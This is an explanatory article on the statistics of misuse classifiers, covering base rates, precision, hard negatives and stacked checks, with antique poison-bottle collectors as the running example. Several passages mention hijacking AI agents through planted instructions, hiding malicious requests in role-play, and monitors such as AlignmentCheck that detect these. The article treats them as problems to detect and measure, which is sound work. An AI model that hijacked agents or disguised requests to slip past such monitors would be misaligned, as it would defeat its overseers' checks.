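# Base rates, false positives and harmless niche interests in misuse classifiers

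## What misuse classifiers decide, and what counts as a niche interest

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores content or user accounts by how likely they are to involve harmful use, and flags those that score above a threshold. AI companies run such systems on chatbot conversations, social media platforms on posts, banks on payments, and some schools on what pupils type. Nearly everything they check is harmless, and the rarer real misuse is, the larger the share of flags raised against people who did nothing wrong. This matters particularly to people with unusual interests, because a classifier often has little information beyond what a text is about and how it is written.

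### From score to action

A misuse classifier scores an input, which may be one message, a whole conversation, a payment or months of account activity. A higher score means the input more closely resembles the training examples labelled as misuse. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it.

A flag means the classifier has decided that an item looks like misuse. The service chooses separately whether to refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model (a fallback), send it to a human reviewer, ban the account or report the person to the authorities. The same mistaken flag can therefore lead to anything from a few seconds' delay to a visit from the police.

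Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model, in this case Claude Fable 5, and block requests that look dangerous. To revise the biology classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules about which content is in scope, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier on the data. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so text that the user never typed can set off a flag.

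Some systems work in stages. In the system card (a safety report) for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treats them as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity and describes safeguards for that level of capability. According to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust, a fast classifier first picks out conversations on those topics, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the response violates the policy. Under that design, the topic alone can trigger the second check but can't get a response blocked.

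A low threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. Some developers deliberately set it low to create a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that they block so that fewer harmful ones get through. How much control the threshold gives them depends on how the scores are spread. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) traced the scores of several guard models (classifiers that screen the prompts and replies of language models) and found that they often jumped from low confidence to near-certain "unsafe" when a single suspicious fragment appeared. If scores bunch at the two ends of the scale like this, moving the threshold changes few decisions, and a harmless text with one alarming phrase can score as high as a real threat. These jumps seem to come from the models' design, since the same paper presents another model, LLaDA-Guard, whose scores rise more smoothly as evidence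 comes in.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Every item is either misuse or benign, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes.

| | Real misuse | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from counting the items in each cell:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that really are misuse: (TP + FN) divided by the total.
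- Recall is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are misuse: TP / (TP + FP).

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that get flagged, and precision is the fraction of flagged items that deserved it. A company can truthfully advertise a tiny false-positive rate for a classifier with poor precision. A harmless person deciding whether to use a service cares mostly about the false-positive rate, while a reviewer looking at a flagged account needs precision to judge how likely the flag is to be right.

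An item can be a message or a user. The choice affects all four rates, because someone who sends thousands of messages has thousands of chances to be flagged.

### Topic, style and intent

A topic signal is evidence from what a text is about, such as viruses, explosives or poisons, while a style signal is evidence from how it reads, such as its dialect, slang or fluency. Dialect can substantially affect how a classifier treats a text. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared how classifiers treat tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and found a bias that usually persisted even among tweets containing the same keywords.

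Intent is what the person means to do with the answer, and it may leave no trace in the text. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when a chatbot declines to help, paired each of its queries with a harmless motive and a malicious one. One query asks for effective ways to make fire without matches. The harmless asker is a camper who wants to learn survival skills, but an arsonist could type the same words. A classifier that receives only the query gets identical input in both cases, so it has to return the same score. More training data would not help, because the input doesn't show which person is asking.

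Sometimes the wording does reveal a purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a test set with benign, malicious and dual-use versions of the same task (a dual-use version could serve either purpose). The subject, type of task and level of detail stay the same across versions. A model that treats the versions differently must be responding to the purpose, since little else varies.

But anyone can state a purpose, and a poisoner pretending to be a nurse can send the same text as a real nurse. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) note in *Paved with True Intents* that people hide malicious requests inside fiction, role-play and educational framing. Anthropic describes the same problem in biology, where capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

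People who have only the text of a difficult prompt may disagree about whether it is harmful. Ferrao and colleagues gathered 1,275 difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset, keeping those to which a trained classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators read each prompt, wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, and labelled the prompt as harmful or safe. On the 225 prompts that more than one annotator read, agreement on the harm label was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts.

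These prompts were deliberately hard, and the original dataset marked 70% of them as adversarial, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. But nobody knew what the prompt writers had really wanted, so even a kappa of 1 would have shown only that the annotators agreed with each other, not that they had judged intent correctly. The study did find that classifiers performed better across five benchmarks when trained to spell out the user's likely intent before giving a label. Those classifiers read the text more carefully, but the "intent" they spell out is still what a reader would infer.

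Most safety classifiers skip even that step and, as Ferrao and colleagues point out, go straight from prompt to label. What they learn then depends on which words and subjects happened to appear with the label "harmful" in training. Research on abusive language has long faced this problem. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that classifiers scored much lower than published results had suggested once the tests reduced the bias in popular datasets. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) cites a case from 2019 in which the way researchers sampled their data left soccer almost exclusively tied to abuse. A classifier trained on such data can score well on a test drawn from the same source by treating any mention of soccer as a sign of abuse.

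Some evidence suggests that modern guard models still rely on vocabulary. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them with a blocklist that removes any text containing certain sexual terms, whatever the context. The kappa between blocklist and guard model was 0.25 for one model and about 0.50 for the other two, and 0.50 is high for models promoted as understanding context. This doesn't prove that the models work like word lists, since both would rightly catch explicit text. The models also flagged material that word lists missed. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the study's four filters had flagged, each guard model marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe.

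Better evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the text. Anthropic's page on its cybersecurity classifiers discusses penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. The work deliberately imitates a crime, and Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either from a prompt, and Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

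### Three standards for a wrong flag

Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the standard used to judge it, and at least three are in use. Under the policy standard, a flag is wrong if the operator's written rules don't prohibit the content. Under the harm standard, it is wrong if answering could not plausibly have helped anyone do serious damage. Under the intent standard, it is wrong if the particular user meant no harm.

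Suppose a service's policy is to block all biology questions, and a schoolchild asks how a virus gets into a cell. Flagging the question is correct by the policy standard, because the rules cover it. The flag is a false positive by the harm standard, because any textbook has the answer, and by the intent standard, because the child wants to finish some homework. For other requests to the same service, the standards disagree in different ways.

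| Request under a policy that blocks all biology | Policy standard | Harm standard | Intent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schoolchild asks how a virus gets into a cell | correct flag | false positive | false positive |
| A vaccine researcher asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen | correct flag | correct flag | false positive |
| A would-be poisoner asks when pharmacists began to use blue glass | false positive | false positive | correct flag |

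The vaccine researcher is a realistic example. Anthropic notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic components of snake venom.

Companies do not always distinguish between the standards. The same Anthropic post defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, which is the policy standard. Earlier, however, it says that Fable 5 deliberately launched with "almost all biology queries blocked", and that this would produce many false positives among legitimate biology users. By the policy standard, most of those blocks were not errors, because the classifier did what its designers intended. The page on cybersecurity uses the harm standard, describing false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked".

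The choice of standard can change a published error rate without changing what happens to anyone. If an operator widens its policy to cover all of biology, every flagged schoolchild counts as a true positive instead of a false positive, and measured precision goes up. The policy standard is practical because anyone with the rulebook and the text can apply it, while the harm standard takes expert judgement. Most flagged people would choose to be judged by the intent standard, but it is the hardest to check, for the same reasons that intent is hard to classify.

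### The long tail of interests

A niche interest is a legitimate hobby, study or line of work that few people share. Research on consumer taste suggests that many ordinary people have at least one.

The term "long tail" comes from retail. If a shop ranks its products by popularity, a few bestsellers form a tall head and very many slow sellers form a long, low tail. In the 2004 magazine article *The Long Tail*, Anderson observed that physical shops have to ignore the tail. A typical record store, for example, needed to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to justify the shelf space. Online retailers have no such limit, and their slow sellers add up to a substantial share of sales.

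Two different populations could produce that pattern. Most people might buy only hits while a minority of enthusiasts buys everything obscure, or nearly everyone might buy mostly hits and occasionally something obscure. Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010), in *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, tried to distinguish these using five large datasets. They had nearly 100 million film ratings from over 400,000 users of Netflix, then a film rental service, and over 700 million song ratings from two million users of Yahoo! Music. They also had a month of Yahoo! searches and a month of clicks on the results, from nearly 60 million people, and a month of web browsing by a panel of about 100,000 Americans.

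They assume that a large physical shop would stock the 3,000 most popular films or the 50,000 most popular songs. They count a user as 100% satisfied if that stock includes everything the user rated, and as 90% satisfied if it includes at least nine-tenths of it. Only 11% of Netflix users and 5% of Yahoo! Music users were 100% satisfied. At the 90% level, the figures were 63% and 32%. Among the Netflix users, 85% gave a high rating to at least one item that a large shop would probably not have carried, as did 91% of the music users, so the obscure items were not just mistakes.

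So the second picture is closer to the truth, but incomplete. Goel and colleagues also simulated users who choose items at random in proportion to their popularity. Only 14% of the simulated film users were 90% satisfied, compared with 63% of real ones. Real users are more conventional than the simulated ones, and they differ more from one another, with some drawing heavily on the hits and others on the tail. Among film and music users, the heaviest raters had the most obscure tastes on average.

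The Netflix data may overstate how common unusual tastes are, because people joined when ordinary shops had failed them and its recommendations then pushed them towards rarities. The authors raise this objection and reply that the pattern also appears in web search and browsing, where neither effect should be strong. A bigger limitation here is that an obscure film doesn't necessarily sound risky, so the study shows that unusual tastes are normal but not how many people have a taste that a classifier would flag.

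False positives may affect both the many people who touch on an alarming topic once or twice and the smaller number of enthusiasts who return to it every week.

### The bottle collectors

Collectors of antique poison bottles are among the devotees. In the nineteenth century, pharmacists sold poisons for medicine, cleaning and pest control in dimly lit homes, often to people who could not read. Manufacturers responded by making poison bottles easy to recognize. Bertsch and Mallamo (2007), in *Poison Bottle*, describe a cobalt blue type that the Whitall-Tatum Company introduced in 1872 and made until about 1920. Other makers used ridges, odd shapes and embossed skulls so that people could recognize the bottles by touch in the dark. Collectors now catalogue and trade these bottles. They have had an association with a quarterly newsletter, and Meyer (2011), in *American Poison Bottle Collectors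 Association*, reports that his granddaughter joined after meeting a member at a bottle show.

Their writing contains many topic signals. Dickman (2003), in *Poisonland*, opens a series for a bottle collectors' magazine with a short history of murder before turning to his main interest, the glass. He explains why arsenic suited poisoners, retells the story of a pope supposedly killed by a poisoned candle, and describes an 1857 Scottish trial over a cup of cocoa that held enough arsenic to kill fifty men. He also mentions that some nineteenth-century bitters contained a source of strychnine.

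A collector of antique poison bottles might ask a chatbot which arsenic compound an 1890s label referred to, or whether the dried residue in a corked strychnine bottle can still kill. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic lists toxicology among the subjects likely to send a Fable 5 user to another model. Flagging the label question would be correct under a policy that covers toxicology, but a false positive if judged by harm and intent. The residue question is harder to judge because a collector deciding whether to wear gloves and someone planning to poison a person could ask it in the same words.

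## Theory: what happens to a good classifier when misuse is rare

Suppose a classifier flags the collector who asked about the residue in a strychnine bottle. How likely this person is to mean harm depends on both the classifier's error rates and how common misuse is among all the conversations it checks.

The invented examples below use the intent standard. The arithmetic is the same for the policy and harm standards, though each would give a different base rate.

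### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts recall (the probability of a flag given misuse) into precision (the probability of misuse given a flag). Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A share b of conversations are misuse and the classifier flags a share r of those, so correct flags make up b × r of all conversations. Benign conversations make up 1 − b of the total and the classifier flags a share f of them, which adds (1 − b) × f in false flags. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

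precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical chatbot service has 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Misuse | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 950 / 50,945, or 1.9%. For every real case there are about 53 false flags.

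The classifier is still useful. A flagged conversation is 186 times as likely to be misuse as one picked at random, and only about 1 in 199,000 unflagged conversations is misuse. But better recall would hardly help the people it flags by mistake. Catching every case of misuse would raise precision only to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half of all flags to be right, the classifier could make only 950 false flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or 1 in 10,500.

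The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of misuse after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by r / f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 95% / 0.5% = 190, so the odds after a flag are 190 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 53. Because the likelihood ratio is a property of the classifier, only the starting odds need to change when the same classifier is applied to another population.

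| Base rate | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 190 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 65.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

Precision and the base rate can also be used to calculate how much a flag raises the odds that an item is bad. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well AI models detect bad citations in papers. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 entries it flagged were fine. A flag therefore only about doubled the odds that an entry was bad, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad entries but had a precision below 3%, because they flagged so many good ones. The tools rank the same by precision at any base rate, since changing the base rate multiplies every tool's odds by the same factor. So a benchmark can show which checker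 is best without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

This analysis assumes the base rate is known. In practice, an operator has to estimate it, usually with a classifier or a labelling model that also makes errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows mathematically that when a language model does the labelling and violations are rare, its false positives distort the estimate far more than the violations it misses. In the worked case, an operator who counted flags would conclude that 0.51% of conversations were misuse, which is 51 times the true rate.

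The standard correction estimates the rate of misuse by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by recall minus the false-positive rate. This recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000 if the operator knows that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.5%. But if a validation sample puts it at 0.49%, the estimate doubles to about 1 in 4,900, and at 0.51% the estimate is negative. An operator can avoid some of this error by having people check a random sample of flags, which measures precision directly. The checkers then have to decide what counts as misuse, which is difficult because it can depend on the user's intent.

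### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, while ignoring how common it was to begin with. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson admits that this surprised him too. (Psychologists have studied the mistake experimentally, including in people who search for rare cases.)

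Psychologists who used tests to classify patients faced this problem decades earlier. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone. If 95% of patients don't have a condition, a clinician who says "no" every time is right 95% of the time, and a test has to beat that. Meehl and Rosen also complained that published studies of such tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers couldn't tell which tests met this standard.

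Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on computer systems. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two attempted intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of its alarms are real. Reducing recall to 70% lowers that share to 58%, a small change given the large drop in recall, as in the chatbot case.

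Axelsson then loosened the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so there would be about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. The one security officer at such a site could probably look into a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that person to learn to ignore them because so few would be real. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, since nobody had tested it with security staff.

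In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Some came close to meeting it, but the anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual for a particular user or computer, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors work. The largest evaluation included attacks that were new to the detectors, but Axelsson suspected that the organisers had not varied the harmless traffic in the same way. If so, the test did not show how the detectors would handle innocent activity that was new to them, such as that of someone with an odd hobby.

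Axelsson acknowledges that his base rate was an assumption and that figures on real intrusions were difficult to get. Newer results weaken his claim that the required false-alarm rate was "perhaps unattainably low". In *HIDBench* (2026), which tests leading language models on intrusion detection, the models averaged a false-positive rate of 0.008% on one dataset, with a precision of 0.893. With that false-positive rate and 95% recall, about 54% of flags in the chatbot example would be right. However, attacks in that dataset looked clearly different from normal activity. On messier datasets, the models either raised more false alarms or missed more attacks. Very low false-positive rates are therefore possible, but they depend on how much the harmless items look like the harmful ones.

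### Strong evidence can still point mostly at innocent people

Suppose that 10,000 of the benign conversations in the worked case concern poison bottles, as do 100 of the 1,000 misuse conversations. The topic then appears in 10% of misuse conversations and 0.1% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. This is strong evidence by any normal standard, and it raises the probability of misuse about 99-fold, from 0.01% to 1%. But about 99 of every 100 conversations on the topic are still benign.

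The collectors are right that nearly all of them are harmless, and the operator is right that the topic carries information. Arguments about topic-based flagging often go wrong by ignoring either fact. An operator who flagged every conversation about poison bottles would have a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, a fifth of the rate for the classifier in the worked case. This rate is low because it averages over nearly ten million people who never mention poison bottles. Among benign conversations that do mention them, the false-positive rate would be 100%.

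The share of flags on a collector's topic that are correct depends on how well the classifier works within that topic. If it keeps a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% there, it flags 95 of 100 misuse conversations and 50 of 10,000 benign ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. Suppose instead that the classifier relies heavily on the word "strychnine" and flags 30% of benign conversations on the topic. It then flags 3,000 benign conversations along with the same 95 misuse ones, and precision falls to 3%. The false-positive rate across all topics can be 0.5% in both cases.

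This also shows why the topic can't be counted twice. If a classifier flags a poison-bottle conversation because of its topic, the flag already includes that evidence. Multiplying the classifier's likelihood ratio of 190 by the topic's 100, and concluding that the conversation is probably misuse, is valid only if the classifier distinguishes benign from harmful conversations as well within the topic as it does elsewhere.

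### What accuracy and ROC curves leave out

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the worked case makes 50,045 errors in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A program that never flags anything makes only 1,000 errors, so its accuracy is 99.99%. By Meehl and Rosen's test, the classifier is worse than never flagging anything, even though it catches 950 cases of misuse. Counting correct decisions only makes sense if a false flag and a missed case are equally bad.

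Researchers more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen misuse item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same whether misuse makes up half of all items or one in a million.

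In the worked case, straight lines from one corner of the ROC plot to the classifier's operating point and on to the opposite corner already enclose an area of 0.97. Most people would call that excellent, but precision is only 1.9%. The area is misleading partly because it weights all false-positive rates equally. An operator with ten million conversations can only use rates below about 1%, and that range contributes at most a hundredth of the total area.

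Precision depends on the base rate, and researchers choose the base rate in their test sets. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) presents a scoring formula for spotting attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. On 10,654 test conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.20% and a precision of 81.5%. *Peak + Accumulation* concludes that the formula's pattern library is specific enough for production use. But 588 of the test conversations, or 5.5%, were attacks. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of 0.75%. Many of the false positives in the test came from role play and creative writing.

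*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studies a different task, in which a language model looks for covert agendas in other models' answers, and it states explicitly that precision depends on prevalence. In one category, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.99 when half of the items were positive. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so at a prevalence of 5% precision would be about 19%.

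*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee that an AI agent's actions will end in something unethical, also discusses the base-rate fallacy, using the example of a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If 8% of user queries are malicious, a figure the paper takes from earlier work on chatbot use, 44% of the detector's flags are correct. An 8% base rate is high compared with 1 in 10,000.

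| Detector | Share of misuse or attacks | Precision there | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 5.5% | 81.5% | 0.75% |
| GPT-4.1, one category, in Srivastav and colleagues | 50% | 82% | 0.05% |
| Example detector in *PreAct-Bench* | 8% | 44% | 0.09% |

The last column is only arithmetic, and some kinds of misuse are surely more common than 1 in 10,000. But it shows that a precision figure means little without the base rate.

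The size of the test also matters. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached a precision of 1.000 at the 8% base rate, meaning it had no false positives, though it missed 31% of the unethical cases. The benchmark has 1,000 paired trajectories, so only about 500 are benign. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 500 correctly. Showing with the same confidence that a classifier meets the 0.0095% rate needed in the worked case would require about 31,500 benign conversations with no false flags, and those conversations would have to be representative of the benign conversations the classifier would see in use.

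### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a benign item that closely resembles misuse. The share of hard negatives in a test can change precision as much as the base rate does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect for detectors of hijacked AI agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, and the detector looks for signs of this in the record of what the agent then did. A false positive here is an alert on a session that no attacker had hijacked.

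They first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The three researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, fixed the thresholds on the training data, and calculated what would happen if attacks were rare.

One detector was a simple statistical model that used the names of the agent's tools and ten features of the agent's behaviour. It had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004.

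The 0.076 figure comes from a test set in which 27% of the benign sessions were hard negatives. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, so the researchers could calculate precision for other mixes of the two while holding everything else fixed.

| Harmless sessions in the test | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary benign sessions only | 0.117 |
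| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

Going from the top row to the bottom lowers precision as much as keeping the ordinary sessions and cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. A developer could triple a detector's published precision by choosing easier harmless examples. Reporting AUROC doesn't prevent this, because it also depends on which harmless examples the researchers put in the test.

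These sessions are synthetic, so results on them can be misleading. One detector in the study, a model that read the full text, had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false positives on the AgentDrift test, but did no better than chance on recorded sessions from another benchmark. The researchers traced its high score to leftover template wording that differed between the types of session. The exact figures of 11.8% and 38.7% are therefore weak evidence about chatbots, though the gap between them is more believable as a general pattern. Srivastav and colleagues saw something similar with simple text classifiers, which often flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

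For a person with a niche interest, the false-positive rate that matters is the one for hard negatives, which an average can hide. Suppose that 1% of benign conversations in the worked case are hard negatives, and that the classifier flags 30% of them but only 0.2% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.5%, but the hard negatives receive about 60% of the false flags.

### Two checks in a row

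One remedy is to have a more careful model check whatever a quick first screen flags, as in OpenAI's staged design. In theory, the improvement can be very large.

Suppose the screen has a false-positive rate of 5%, the careful check has a rate of 1%, and each has a recall of 95%. In the worked case, the screen passes on 950 misuse conversations and 499,950 benign ones. That is too many false positives to act on directly, but the careful check now has 95% fewer conversations to review, and the base rate among them is about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the two stages make errors independently, the careful check flags 1% of the remaining benign conversations, or about 5,000. The combined false-positive rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. Recall drops to 95% × 95% = 90%, so about 900 real cases remain, and precision is about 15%. In odds form, the likelihood ratios of 19 and 95 together multiply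 the prior odds of misuse by 1,805.

This improvement depends almost entirely on the two stages making independent errors, meaning that a benign conversation wrongly flagged by the screen is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the careful check. There is little reason to expect that, since the conversations that reach the careful check are the ones with something suspicious about them. If the careful check wrongly flags 10% of the benign conversations that reach it instead of 1%, the combined false-positive rate rises to 0.5% and precision falls below 2%, about the same as for the single classifier. If the errors overlap as much as possible, every benign conversation that the careful check would wrongly flag is also flagged by the screen, so the screen saves computing time but prevents no false flags.

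At one extreme, the two systems' errors are independent. The screen would then flag 500 of the poison-bottle collectors' 10,000 benign conversations, and the careful check would flag 5 of those. At the other extreme, both systems react to the topic and flag everything about poison bottles, including all 10,000 benign conversations and the 100 misuse conversations. Precision within the topic is then about 1%, the same as if neither system had been used. The overall figures could still look fine, because the second check does clear random mistakes on other topics. So an operator has to measure the careful model's false-positive rate on the conversations the screen sends it, by topic if possible, rather than on ordinary traffic.

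Direct evidence on shared errors is scarce. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set, with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two agreed on which sessions to flag with a kappa of 0.69. Some agreement is natural, since both were often right. But given the study's reported flag rates, two models with independent errors would have reached a kappa of only about 0.35 to 0.5, depending on the test set. So they seem to have shared errors, although the figure doesn't separate shared false alarms from shared misses. Both models also used the same prompt, and a system whose stages use different evidence might do better. For example, if a second stage checks whether an account belongs to a registered laboratory, there is no reason to expect it to be wrong about the same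 people as a model that reads their messages.

### When low precision is worth accepting

A classifier with low precision may still be worth running. People keep smoke alarms that mostly react to burnt toast, because false alarms are a small nuisance and a fire can kill them. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body so often responds with panic, pain or vomiting when there is no danger. Its example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, there will be no lion about 99 times out of 100, but running is still the right decision each time.

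The general version comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that a conversation is misuse, given everything the classifier has seen. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a benign conversation and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

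flag when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The flags in the worked case are right 1.9% of the time, so on average they are worthwhile if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false flag. Almost anyone would put the ratio far higher than that for help with a biological weapon.

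The threshold applies to each conversation, though, and 1.9% is an average over all the flags. Some flagged conversations may have a 60% chance of being misuse and others 0.1%. With a threshold of 1%, the operator should not act on the second group, even though the average is above the threshold.

The p in the rule also has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives both the general cost rule and a way to adjust a probability to a new base rate. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that an example is harmful in that balanced data. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.19%. The adjustment assumes that only the base rate has changed, so benign conversations in real use must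 look like the benign ones in training. A larger share of hard negatives in real use would break that assumption.

The rule gives absurd results for catastrophes if one chooses the costs carelessly. Suppose that a wrongly refused request costs $10 in lost time and annoyance, and that a successful attack would cost $1 billion. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 in 100 million. The base rate is 1 in 10,000, so every conversation is far above the threshold before the classifier is even run, and the rule implies that the operator should refuse every request and close the service.

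Treating each missed misuse conversation as a successful attack overstates c_FN. Most people who ask for help with something terrible never do it, and some who would do it could find the information elsewhere. A more realistic c_FN is the damage that a correct flag can be expected to prevent. If one misuse conversation in a million would lead to the attack, and refusing always stops it, a correct flag is worth $1,000. The threshold is then about 1%, and the average flag, at 1.9%, is above it. If refusing stops only one attack in ten, a correct flag is worth $100 for a catastrophe of the same size. The threshold rises to 9%, and the average flag is below it. Nobody knows well how often misuse conversations would lead to attacks or how often refusing would stop them, and these two probabilities can matter more than the classifier's error rates.

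Nesse's lion example assumes that running away gives complete protection. A misuse flag may give much less, especially when a person has to act on it. If reviewers stop taking alarms seriously because 98% are false, as Axelsson feared, the false alarms also make the true ones less useful. A determined attacker can also rephrase the request or switch to another service, which the collector asking about an old label may not bother to do.

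The cost of a false flag depends on what happens next. Keeping the value of a correct flag at $1,000, some invented costs give very different thresholds:

| Action after a flag | Cost to an innocent user | Flag when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds' delay | $0.10 | 0.01% |
| A refused request | $10 | 1% |
| A lost account | $500 | 33% |
| A visit from the police | $10,000 | 91% |

The same flag can be strong enough evidence to justify a short delay but far too weak to justify a ban. It would therefore make sense for an operator to set several thresholds and require much stronger evidence for harsher actions. Harsher actions may also prevent more harm, which would lower their thresholds somewhat, but the operator would have to show that they prevent more harm.

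Stakes can vary from case to case too. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys a customer, while approving one earns 2% of its value. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, while approving one costs the bank its full value. So the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, a classifier could reasonably flag questions about making pathogens at a lower probability of misuse than questions about picking locks.

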